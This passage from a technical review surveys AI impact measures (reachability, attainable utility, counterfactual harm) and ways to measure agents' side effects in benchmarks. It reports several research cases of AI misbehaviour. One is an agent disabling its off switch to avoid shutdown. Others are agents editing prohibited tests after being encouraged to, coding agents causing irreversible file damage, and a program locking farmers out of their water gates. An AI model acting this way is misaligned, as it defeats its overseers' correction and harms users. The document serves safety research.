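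Hobson replied that consequences could separate some of these cases without human judgement. If the industrial water is going into a nuclear reactor that will explode when the salts are wrong, the kick eventually releases a lot of energy in a predictable way, which doesn't happen with ordinary water. This works for the reactor, but the bath water affects little except the widow. A longer list of variables could include her grief, but a designer would add grief because people care about it.

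Alexander Turner, who works on a different kind of impact measure, agreed that it is hard to infer from the state of the world what would affect people least, but argued that a measure shouldn't try. He thought it should instead stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want. Victoria Krakovna answered that the problem remains, because a measure with no information about preferences gives the same penalty for kicking either bucket, whether or not the water is precious.

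In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that a measure that is both useful and free of values is probably impossible, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. She had doubts about the bucket example but accepted the general conclusion. She suggested that preferences could enter through the choice of variables or through the weights on different outcomes. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching an AI human values in general. One possible advantage is that people could inspect the impact part of the objective separately from the rest.

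The argument shows that a measure needs some information about values, but not how much. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Krakovna wrote that an impact measure is still worthwhile if it needs less of this information than full value learning does. Armstrong agreed and, like Naiff and Goel, expected people with very different values to agree on what counts as a low impact, so a designer would need information only about the values those people share.

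Naiff and Goel suggest a cautious way to combine people's judgements where they differ. If d_A and d_B are the impacts that two people assign to a change, the agent uses the larger of the two:

d = max(d_A, d_B).

Neither person then suffers a change that they consider large but the agent considers small. But the rule becomes much stricter as the number of people grows. If 999 people rate kicking the bucket at 0 and the widow rates it at 9, the combined impact is 9. With billions of people, somebody will object strongly to almost anything, so the agent again does nothing. An average would let the agent work but would reduce the widow's objection to 0.009. Choosing a rule between these extremes means deciding whose objections count.

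They also argue that an impact measure can tolerate more errors than a complete account of human values. An agent that keeps its impact below a limit ε needs accurate estimates mainly for changes near or below ε. It doesn't have to know whether one disaster is twice as bad as another, as long as it rates both above the limit. This makes the task easier, but the measure still fails if the estimated impact of even one disaster is below ε.

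### When the agent's concepts change

A designer defines the variables in terms of the agent's current model of the world, which changes as the agent learns. Naiff and Goel compare this to a person losing faith in a religion. The person used to consider private blasphemy a serious matter and now thinks it has no impact, although the act is the same. An AI that revises its beliefs about the world could similarly stop counting some changes that still matter to people. Armstrong calls the general problem model splintering, because one concept can break into several when the model behind it improves.

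Suppose, for example, that a designer penalises an agent for changes in total cholesterol before anyone distinguishes LDL from HDL. The agent later discovers the difference. The penalty is still well defined, because the agent can still calculate the total, but the agent now knows how to swap one type for the other without changing that total. The designer might want to penalise changes in LDL, in HDL or in the risk of heart disease, and the original definition doesn't specify which.

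The theory of causal abstraction offers a partial test, which treats the agent's new model as the detailed one and its old model as the summary. If the old model is a valid abstraction of the new one, the old variables still have definite effects and the penalty can keep using them. If it isn't, as with total cholesterol, somebody has to choose new variables. The test doesn't identify the replacements, because choosing them requires knowing what the old variables were for.

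Defining a variable by a physical object, such as the wire from the Shanghai stock exchange, doesn't avoid the problem. If the exchange moves to a different network, the old wire carries the same noise with or without the AI. The variable then adds nothing to the measured impact, however much the AI affects share prices.

Naiff and Goel propose training an AI on people's ratings of impact only after it has learned about the world. A separate component could learn to predict the ratings, so this training would leave the AI's picture of the world unchanged. That protects the concept of impact during training, but an AI that keeps learning afterwards will form concepts that the raters never saw. Its predicted ratings for cases involving those concepts depend on how it extends the original ratings.

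## Measures based on reachable states, attainable goals and harm

An impact measure can compare what an agent could still achieve in each of the two worlds, without needing a list of physical variables. Breaking a vase then counts as an impact because no sequence of actions can restore it. Definitions of harm similarly compare how well off a person is with how much better off they would have been in the other world.

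### Values and reachability

A value function gives the highest total reward that an agent can expect from a state onwards. For a reward function r, it is

V_r(s) = max over policies of E[r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

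The reachability of a state y from a state s, written R(s; y), is the value at s of the goal of reaching y, with a reward of 1 on arrival. If the shortest route takes N steps, R(s; y) = γᴺ, where γ is the discount factor. If there is no route, R(s; y) = 0. If transitions are random, R(s; y) is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves.

The simplest measure of this kind is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), which measures how hard it would be to return from the actual state s to the baseline state s′. Krakovna and colleagues object that it reaches its maximum after any irreversible step, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. If a task requires such a step, such as breaking an egg to make an omelette, the measure gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage.

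Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the losses over every possible state y in the set S:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces the target states with a set of reward functions, which need not include the one the designer wants. At each step, its method, attainable utility preservation, calculates how much value the agent could attain under each reward function after its action and after doing nothing, and adds up the absolute differences. It then divides the sum by the total value attainable after doing nothing, so that doubling all the rewards would leave the penalty unchanged.

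These measures share the form

d(s, s′) = Σ w_x f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s)),

where x runs over the goals, w_x is the weight of each goal and f turns a difference in value into a penalty.

| Measure | Goals x | Function f |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Return to the baseline state | Loss only |
| Relative reachability | Reach each state, with equal weights | Loss only |
| Attainable utility | Maximise each reward function in a chosen set | Absolute change |

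Krakovna and colleagues point out that the choice of f does not depend on the other choices, so a designer could also use absolute changes in reachability or losses in attainable utility.

### Two vases

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate relative reachability with a room containing two vases. The agent can break either vase in a single step but cannot mend it. Each vase is either intact or broken, so the room has four states. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities from three of these states are as follows.

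| Starting from | Both whole | First broken | Second broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| First broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the baseline is the room with both vases whole, breaking the first vase lowers the value in the first column by 1 and the value in the third by 0.9, so the relative reachability penalty is (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475. Breaking both vases gives a penalty of (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.70. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases.

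For attainable utility, suppose the designer lists three goals, each worth one point for every step in which it holds.

| Goal | Value with both whole | Value with first broken | Value with both broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vase whole | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second vase whole | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both vases broken | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Before rescaling, the average absolute change is (10 + 0 + 0.9)/3 = 3.6 for breaking the first vase and (10 + 10 + 1.9)/3 = 7.3 for breaking both. If the designer had listed only the second goal, the penalty for breaking the first vase would be zero.

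Empowerment, another candidate, is the Shannon capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to the future state. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. It is therefore 2 bits with both vases whole, 1 bit with either one broken and 0 bits with both broken. A penalty on lost empowerment does not distinguish a room with only the first vase broken from a room with only the second broken, since both have 1 bit. Relative reachability puts the two rooms 0.25 apart, because the agent can reach a state from each that it cannot reach from the other.

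### Why count gains as well as losses

Turner and colleagues penalise the absolute change in an agent's ability to achieve goals, so gains count as well as losses. Penalising gains seems odd, but they defend it with the example of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down. After a shutdown, the agent could achieve none of its goals. If it disables the off switch, all its attainable values rise compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero, while a penalty on absolute change would be large.

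The same rule also discourages welcome changes. An agent that repairs a bridge makes many goals easier to achieve and is penalized for each one. Krakovna and colleagues mention this drawback. The choice between the two functions therefore depends on whether the designer worries more that the agent will gain power or that it will be too cautious to be useful.

### Future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) bases its measure on the concern that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent gets extra reward for being able to complete a random future task. Task i has probability F(i) and consists of reaching one goal state, so the extra reward is proportional to Σ F(i) γ^Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is the number of steps to that state.

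On its own, this reward encourages interference. Suppose the world will change from state A to state B unless the agent prevents it, and nothing can change it back. From A the agent could still reach either state, but from B it could reach only B. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent gains by preventing the change if

F(A) > (1 − γ) F(B).

With γ = 0.99, it would leave the world alone only if tasks that need B were at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need A.

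To remove this incentive, they imagine a second agent that starts from the baseline state and attempts the same future task. The real agent earns its reward only when both have finished, so γ^Nᵢ becomes γ^max(Nᵢ, N′ᵢ), where N′ᵢ is the second agent's number of steps. The real agent gains nothing by keeping open a task that would have become impossible anyway. In a world without chance, the amount by which its reward falls short of the maximum is

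γ^N′ᵢ − γ^max(Nᵢ, N′ᵢ) = max(γ^N′ᵢ − γ^Nᵢ, 0),

which is the loss in relative reachability for that goal. The two methods therefore create the same incentives if every state is equally likely to be a future goal. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, without chance, doing nothing maximises the additional reward.

The proof fails when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose the future task needs a whole vase and delay barely reduces the reward. Their formula treats the real and imagined rooms as independent, so the vase survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the agent does nothing. If the agent blocks the person's way, the probability rises to 1 × 0.9 = 0.90, so it again has an incentive to interfere. If the same random events happened in both rooms, the probability would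 be 0.90 either way. Krakovna and colleagues would like to use this joint counterfactual but see no clear way to do so outside a simulator.

### Paying only for the final state

Griffin and co-authors (2022) studied distance-impact penalties, which charge the agent for changes in its distance from a reference state. Let D(s) be that distance. The penalty at step t is γD(sₜ₊₁) − D(sₜ), so moving away costs points and moving back earns them. Over T steps, the discounted total is

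Σ γᵗ [γD(sₜ₊₁) − D(sₜ)] = [γD(s₁) − D(s₀)] + [γ²D(s₂) − γD(s₁)] + … + [γᵀD(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹D(s_T₋₁)].

Every term except the first and last distances cancels, leaving γᵀD(s_T) − D(s₀). If the agent starts at the reference state, the total is γᵀD(s_T).

An agent that moves a chair to clean the floor and then puts it back receives no net penalty. This is an advantage over the stepwise baseline with rollouts, under which closing a door does not cancel the penalty for opening it. But harm that leaves no trace at the end also receives no penalty, as with the test for undetectability.

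A second weakness is that the factor γᵀ lets the agent reduce the penalty by prolonging the episode. With γ = 0.99, waiting 100 steps after finishing the task cuts the penalty to 37% of its size. If the episode never ends and the distance has a maximum, the penalty approaches zero whatever the agent does.

### Tests in small worlds

The first tests used gridworlds, simulated floor plans of at most a few dozen squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the agent's goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. Both routes make the exact starting position unreachable, so agents with an unreachability penalty took the shortest route under every baseline. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the longer route.

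Across this test and two others with conveyor belts, Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and attainable utility did best with the stepwise inaction baseline. Relative reachability without discounting also did well with a baseline of inaction from the start. However, they tuned the weight of each penalty using a hidden score that already counted the side effects. A designer who had such a score in practice could use it as the reward.

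Turner and colleagues ran five tests with 30 randomly generated reward functions. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate (Options), bumping into a person (Damage), disabling its off-switch (Correction), rescuing a vase and then letting it break (Offset), and stopping a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). They also varied one element of their method at a time.

| Agent | Tests it failed |
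|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction, planning ahead | None |
| Same, with the starting state as baseline | Correction, Interference |
| Same, with inaction from the start as baseline | Offset |
| Same, counting losses only | Correction |
| Attainable utility without planning | Correction |
| Relative reachability, losses only, inaction from the start | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

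Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used their baseline and absolute differences, so the table is mainly evidence about those two choices.

The agent without planning failed Correction because the shutdown comes after a delay. Suppose the only listed goal is to stay switched on, at one point per step, with the paper's γ of 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it gives 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though doing nothing until the shutdown would forfeit almost all of that value. Planning nine steps ahead reveals this larger difference.

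In further runs of the Options test, five random reward functions were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. This correlation may partly result from how they generated the goals. A random function gives some reward to every state, so closing off a large share of the states is likely to reduce the reward attainable under most such functions. Human goals can depend on a few particular states, such as one in which a widow still has her husband's bath water.

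The 2020 experiments on future tasks added puzzles based on the game Sokoban, in which an agent collects coins by pushing boxes out of the way. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode.

| Additional reward | Sushi: interference | Vase: broken | Box: trapped | Two boxes: trapped | Three boxes: trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
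| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Here Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest weight that still let the agent do its task. Choosing the weight this way requires no knowledge of the side effects. The agents rewarded for being able to return to the start trapped every box, because collecting a coin had already made returning impossible. In the largest puzzle, the neural network removed about two thirds of the side effects, though it estimates the values instead of computing them exactly.

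Relative reachability takes a lot of memory because it is defined over all pairs of states. Twenty vases that can each be whole or broken have about a million states and a trillion pairs. Attainable utility needs only one value function for each listed goal.

### SafeLife and later work

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) turned Conway's Game of Life into a larger test. An agent moves through a grid of living and dead cells, builds or removes patterns for points, and can disturb other patterns. Levels vary at random, and one small disturbance can spread for many steps. The paper also reports results for a simple penalty on disturbed cells. A heavier penalty almost always reduced task performance, and no single weight was clearly best. In one difficult task, even a mild penalty almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit, without making it safer.

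Learning random goals over everything the agent sees would take far too much experience in such a world, so Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single additional goal in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They compared the resulting agent with one that pursued only SafeLife's points. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which introduces another method for the same benchmark, their work suggests that attainable utility could replace SafeLife's own measure of side effects. Designers would then not have to list which patterns an agent must leave alone, at least in worlds like this one.

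More recent work still compares values but changes how the comparison is made. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) estimates values from situations that the agent imagines, uses the stepwise inaction baseline, and penalises only negative effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) accepts any scoring function in place of the values, adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent runs, and gives guarantees on how often violations occur. Using an arbitrary scoring function avoids solving a planning problem for every goal, but the guarantees cover only what the scores and the definition of a violation capture.

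### Whose abilities the measure protects

Reachability measures still depend on the choice of variables, because someone has to define the states. Suppose the description of the two-vase room also records whether the floor has a permanent scratch, which doubles the number of states to eight. Without discounting, scratching the floor makes four of the eight states unreachable, and so does breaking the first vase, so both have a penalty of 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about and learning the weights from human feedback. Attainable utility can leave the scratch unpenalized if no listed goal depends on it, but the penalty then depends on the choice of goals instead of the choice of variables.

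A measure based on the agent's own abilities also depends on how skilled the agent is. If the agent can mend a vase in ten steps, then with γ = 0.99, breaking the vase reduces the reachability of the original room from 1 to only 0.90, rather than to 0 as it would if the agent couldn't mend it. A more capable agent therefore receives a smaller penalty for the same breakage, even if it never makes the repair.

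The more serious gap is that these measures can miss harm to other people. Suppose the program in the valley changes the password for the gates and doesn't share the new one. It can still bring about every river level it could before, so relative reachability is zero, but the farmers have lost control of their water. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes both future tasks and attainable utility because the options they protect are the agent's own. Its method first limits harm to the people affected and lets the agent pursue its objective only within that limit.

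A designer could instead compute the value functions for the farmers. This would register the changed password, but it requires a model of what farmers can do, how they would respond and which goals they might have. That is much of the information about people that the original approach was meant to avoid needing.

### Harm as a one-sided difference

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure effects on a person directly. They start from a common philosophical definition, the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. Let U be the person's utility, a be the action and ā be a default action. The expected harm is

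h(a) = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))],

where the expectation runs over pairs of outcomes for the same person. Reversing the subtraction gives the expected benefit. This has the same form as a loss-only penalty with a single goal, but the goal is now the person's own welfare.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With treatment 1, half of the 40% who are not cured recover anyway, so both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%.

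| Share of patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with treatment | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0 | 0.10 |

Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.10 because it kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without treatment. Benefit minus harm is 0.30 for both treatments, which equals the rise in the recovery rate from 0.50 to 0.80. An agent that maximises recovery is therefore indifferent between them. Subtracting λ times the harm from the utility breaks the tie. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.80 and treatment 2 scores 0.70.

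Richens and colleagues then applied the method to aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug, using a statistical model of data from randomised trials. A dose below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on how the model represents differences between patients, because no trial shows how the same patient would have fared on two doses.

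A harm penalty also differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, an AI manages an investment with an uncertain return. It can multiply the stake, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds $10 in every case. An agent that penalises the variance of the return never picks the trade, because the trade leaves the variance unchanged. If the agent is cautious enough, it cancels the investment, even though the owner expected to gain from it. An agent that penalises harm has no reason to cancel, because market losses that would have occurred anyway don't count against it.

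### Why harm needs paired outcomes

As with chaotic effects, the result depends on whether one averages before or after comparing outcomes. If one averages first, the untreated recovery rate minus the treated rate is 0.50 − 0.80, which is negative, so neither treatment appears to do any harm. To detect the deaths that treatment 2 causes, one has to compare each patient's outcomes with and without treatment before averaging.

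A trial shows only the recovery rates. For either treatment, these are compatible with any harm from 0, where everyone who dies would have died anyway, to 0.20, where everyone who dies would otherwise have recovered. A doctor might distinguish the treatments by the cause of death, which the recovery rates don't include.

Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm when the causal model is unknown. This prevents an agent from underestimating harm, but in their example the bound is 0.20 for both treatments, so it loses the distinction between them that the definition was meant to capture.

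They also prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on the context, the action and its outcome. Given two actions other than the default, one can construct, under mild conditions, two worlds with identical outcome statistics such that the first action does more harm in one world and the second does more harm in the other. The objective ranks the actions the same way in both worlds, so in at least one of them it allows needless harm. Richens and colleagues conclude that safe agents need counterfactual reasoning. The construction is also a problem for such agents, because they could not determine which of the two worlds they are in from any amount of outcome data.

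Chaos makes the problem worse. In the valley, a storm has probability 0.50 whether the program is on or off. If a storm lowers the fishery's utility by one unit, the program's expected harm through storms could be anything from 0 to 0.50, and is 0.25 if storms in the two worlds are independent. A harm-averse program might keep a gate closed because opening it could cause a storm, even though opening it is equally likely to prevent one.

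Despite these difficulties, researchers have extended the idea to sequences of decisions. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's reward at every step is the outcome minus β times a harm rate, which is measured against a reference action. The reference action can be fixed in advance or come from an existing policy, such as standard medical practice.

### A rival account of harm

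Counterfactual harm depends on the default action, which Richens and colleagues consider a strength. If a doctor with a duty to give treatment 1 does nothing and the patient dies, the natural default is treatment 1, so the omission is harmful. If a passer-by does nothing, the natural default is also to do nothing, so the harm is zero. To choose between these defaults, whoever applies the formula must already know whether the person had a duty to treat.

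Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed an alternative that uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an action harms someone if the person ends up below the default level and the action caused that outcome instead of a better one that another action would have produced. When testing for causation, one may hold other variables at their actual values.

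This last rule matters when someone else would have done the same damage. Suppose Alice robs Bob, and Eve would have robbed him if Alice had not. Bob would have lost his money either way, so the simple comparison shows no harm. But Eve did not actually rob Bob. If her behaviour is held fixed, Bob would have kept his money without Alice's robbery, so Alice harmed him. Richens and colleagues have a version of their measure that gives the same answer by ignoring Alice's influence on Eve, but the analyst has to choose that version.

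Their main counterexample to the rival account is an officer who leaves a drowning soldier in a river. One sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter fires. A rescue would have succeeded if the first sharpshooter's actual inaction were held fixed, so the rival account counts the officer's choice as harmful, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

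The two cases have the same structure but opposite correct answers, so neither always fixing other people's behaviour nor always letting it change works for both. The rival definition is also harder to compute, because it requires searching through alternative actions and sets of variables to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues note that it therefore can't be applied to their drug model, which has a continuous range of doses.

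## Estimating impact from experiments, records and simulations

Every calculation so far started from known probabilities, such as 0.20 and 0.30 for a low river. In practice, somebody has to estimate them, and how hard that is depends mostly on whether anyone can run the same situation both with and without the intervention.

### Running both worlds

The best case is an environment that an engineer can reset, such as a simulator or a copy of a database. The engineer runs it many times with the agent's action and many times without, then estimates the impact as the difference between the two average results. Resetting gives every run the same starting conditions, so only the action and chance can make the averages differ.

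Repetition deals with chance. With n simulated months in each group, the standard error of the effect in the valley, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.30 × 0.70/n + 0.20 × 0.80/n).

At n = 100, the standard error is 0.061. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so an estimate of 0.10 has an interval from −0.02 to 0.22, and the program might have no effect. At n = 1,000, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.14.

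Reusing the same random numbers in both groups makes the estimate more precise without changing its expected value. In the original valley model, the two runs in a pair then differ in only 10% of cases, always in the same direction, so 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.03.

Resetting a simulation and repeating the same actions does not always reproduce the original run. AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents carry out errands in nine simulated apps, including ones for payments, email and music. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in an AppWorld archive, using fresh copies of the apps. Under the archive's declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the same printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the difference came from harmless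 text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. When only databases and test results are compared, 66 runs match under the declared settings and 70 match with the generator reset before every step.

In one case, two replays had identical database rows but were at different positions in the generator's sequence. The same password-reset request then made their databases differ. An auditor who overlooks such hidden state will find differences that the agent's action did not cause.

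### Comparing the state before and after

Most tests of AI agents use a single run and compare the final state with the expected one. One run is enough to measure the agent's impact in a sandbox where only the agent changes anything, because the starting state is also the state that inaction would have produced.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, apply this to copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. They save every table before and after a task and list the rows that the agent added, deleted or modified. Each task specifies the required changes and some fields to ignore, such as timestamps. Any other change counts as a side effect and fails the run. Nine models passed between 29% and 76% of the 224 tasks, but the failures include unfinished work as well as side effects.

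AppWorld's own tests check which tables changed and whether existing records survived. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, describes a task where an agent must request money from three colleagues. An agent that asks one of them twice still passes, because the tests match requests to people without counting them. Abrich took correct runs of 48 tasks and repeated the last change in each. The tests rejected nine of the edited runs. In 33 others, the repeat added no recorded change, and the remaining six passed despite a real duplicate. A rule on the number of new records caught all six. Abrich designed the edits after reading the tests' source code, so six in 48 is not an estimate of how often such gaps occur.

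*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that indicated whether recovery was possible, 40% described damage that nobody could fully repair. The paper also introduces YoloFS, a filesystem that lists each command's changes and holds them back until the user approves them.

The test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which an ordinary command hid some damage, such as a code formatter that also deletes documentation. Every run began with a fresh folder, and a checker compared the final files with the expected ones. Without YoloFS, the agent Claude Code stopped to ask the user in one task and let the damage happen in the other ten. With YoloFS, the agent had a complete list of changes but still had to judge which ones mattered. It reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it saw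 the changes and accepted them. For instance, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and took this for normal behaviour.

A list of changes also doesn't show which ones are permanent. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, who develop a database tool, gave small models access to nine database systems and then tried to undo the damage with each system's own recovery features. This tests reachability in practice, by trying to return to the earlier state. With default settings, the share of trials with permanent loss of protected rows ranged from zero of 432 on Cassandra, which saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The comparison is rough because more than half of the trials with a loss lost only a backup copy, and the test set-up had purged a MySQL log that might have helped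 with recovery.

When other people use the same system, this comparison attributes their changes to the agent, which is the usual fault of a starting-state baseline. Sandboxes without hazards can also make agents look safer than they are. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran 618 AppWorld tasks in matched versions that differed only in planted hazards, such as a message from a third person contradicting the user or an error that didn't reveal whether a payment had gone through. Across 16 models, the share of runs with an irreversible effect outside the task rose from 1.5% in the clean version to 20.0% with all the hazards present. Because nothing else differed, the hazards must have caused the rise.

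### Tossing a coin during a run

When nobody can restore an earlier state to try the alternative, researchers can still estimate an intervention's impact by randomizing when it happens. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) do this in *Knowing When to Intervene* by tossing a coin at every decision point in an agent's run. In one of their tests, an agent handles orders for a simulated shop. Each time it proposes a call to an outside tool, the coin determines whether a stronger model reviews the call or the tool executes it directly. The run continues after each toss, so it contains many small experiments.

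The effect of one review depends on what happens later. Let h be the history so far, Y the final outcome and π the rule for later reviews. The effect at that point is

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h],

where 1 means a review and 0 means none. Sawarni and colleagues estimate it with coin tosses continuing afterwards and with no later reviews at all. The second version resembles stepwise inaction with rollouts, which also removes every later action. They also compare whole policies, such as reviewing every cancellation, with never reviewing anything.

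In another test, an agent had up to six attempts at programming problems, some with contradictory tests. After each of the first five failures, a coin flip determined whether the agent received a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. After the first failure, the message raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 6.1). After the fifth failure, with one attempt left, it raised the rate by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9).

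The researchers also tested their method by using 2,280 randomised runs in the shop to predict how much each of nine review policies would improve on never reviewing, then running each policy 456 times. The estimate from these direct runs fell inside the predicted interval for eight of the nine policies. The agents used fairly small models. The researchers did not adjust the intervals for the number of groups of decisions they examined.

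These experiments measure how reviews and messages affect an agent, but the same design would also work for measuring the agent's effect on its surroundings. A coin flip would determine whether the agent took its proposed action or did nothing, and Y would be the number of records that changed outside the task. The design requires that one run not affect another, which is difficult to ensure. Agents that share a database or a river violate this condition.

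### What existing logs can settle

Organisations often have thousands of logged runs and want to know what would have happened under a different rule. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider a safety gate that blocks any action with a high risk score. They replay each logged run up to the first action that the new gate would have blocked.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 runs, and the gate would have intervened in 100 of them. Of the 900 unaffected runs, 18 caused harm. Of the other 100, ten caused harm, three of them before the action the gate would have blocked. If the gate ends a run when it blocks an action, the harm rate with the gate in place is (18 + 3)/1,000 = 2.1%. If the log records only whether harm occurred, not when, the rate could be anything from 1.8% to 2.8%.

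If the gate instead refuses the action and lets the agent try again, the log doesn't contain what the agent would have tried. Any of the 97 runs without earlier harm might then have caused harm, so the rate lies between 2.1% and 11.8%. Restoring the state just before each refusal and running the agent from there can narrow this range. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to determine whether either of two such gates was acceptable. Rerunning only the blocked runs was enough for both gates, and took half as many agent calls as a live trial.

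All of this assumes that nothing else changes along with the gate and that the agent doesn't act differently because it knows about the gate. These assumptions can fail when an organisation updates the agent's model or mentions the gate in the agent's instructions.

Saved states also let an experimenter separate a change in the world from the agent's beliefs about it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) resumes AppWorld runs just after a database change, in four versions: the change is either present or absent, and the agent's record reports either success or failure. This design can isolate the effect of the changed database while the agent's information stays the same. The experiment includes 65 groups of tasks and 1,040 continuations.

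### One world and no rerun

Analysts cannot observe the same valley, country or economy without the intervention, so they have to predict what would have happened there from places it did not reach. The synthetic control method does this with a weighted average of such places, known as donors.

Suppose two other rivers have no gate program. Before the program started, the water level of the valley's river always equalled 0.6 times the first river's level plus 0.4 times the second's.

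| Month | First river | Second river | Weighted average | Valley's river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2, before | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3, before | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4, after | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

In month 4 the average predicts 1.4 metres, so the estimated effect of the program is −0.2 metres. With real data no weights fit perfectly. The analyst looks for weights wⱼ that minimise

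Σ (Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ)²

over the months t before the intervention, where Y₁ₜ is the valley's level and Yⱼₜ that of donor j. The weights usually have to be positive and add up to 1, which keeps the prediction within the range of the donors.

According to *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods* (2021), researchers commonly justify synthetic control with a linear factor model. The model assumes that, without the intervention, every place responds to the same few hidden influences, such as rainfall, and that each place's sensitivities to them are fixed. If a weighted average of other places has the same sensitivities as the valley, it will keep tracking the valley. The prediction fails if a new dam changes how the second river responds to rain.

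The standard example of the synthetic control method is a study of Proposition 99, a 1988 California law that raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. In 2010, Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used data from 38 other states to build a "synthetic California", a weighted average of about 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut. By comparing the real California with this average, they estimated that the law lowered yearly cigarette sales by almost 20 packs per person between 1989 and 2000.

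Dmitry Arkhangelsky and colleagues later recomputed the estimate as 19.6 packs with a standard error of 9.9, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 39 packs. The law very probably reduced sales, but the size of the reduction is highly uncertain, even with nineteen years of records before the law.

When only one state is treated, analysts use placebo tests to judge whether the estimated effect could be due to chance. They pretend that each donor state passed the law and compute its "effect" in the same way. Abadie and colleagues divided each state's prediction error after 1988 by its error before. California had the largest ratio of all 39 states, which would happen by luck with probability 1/39, or 0.026. With fewer than 20 places, this test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) proposes a version that detected effects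 more often in simulations with the same data.

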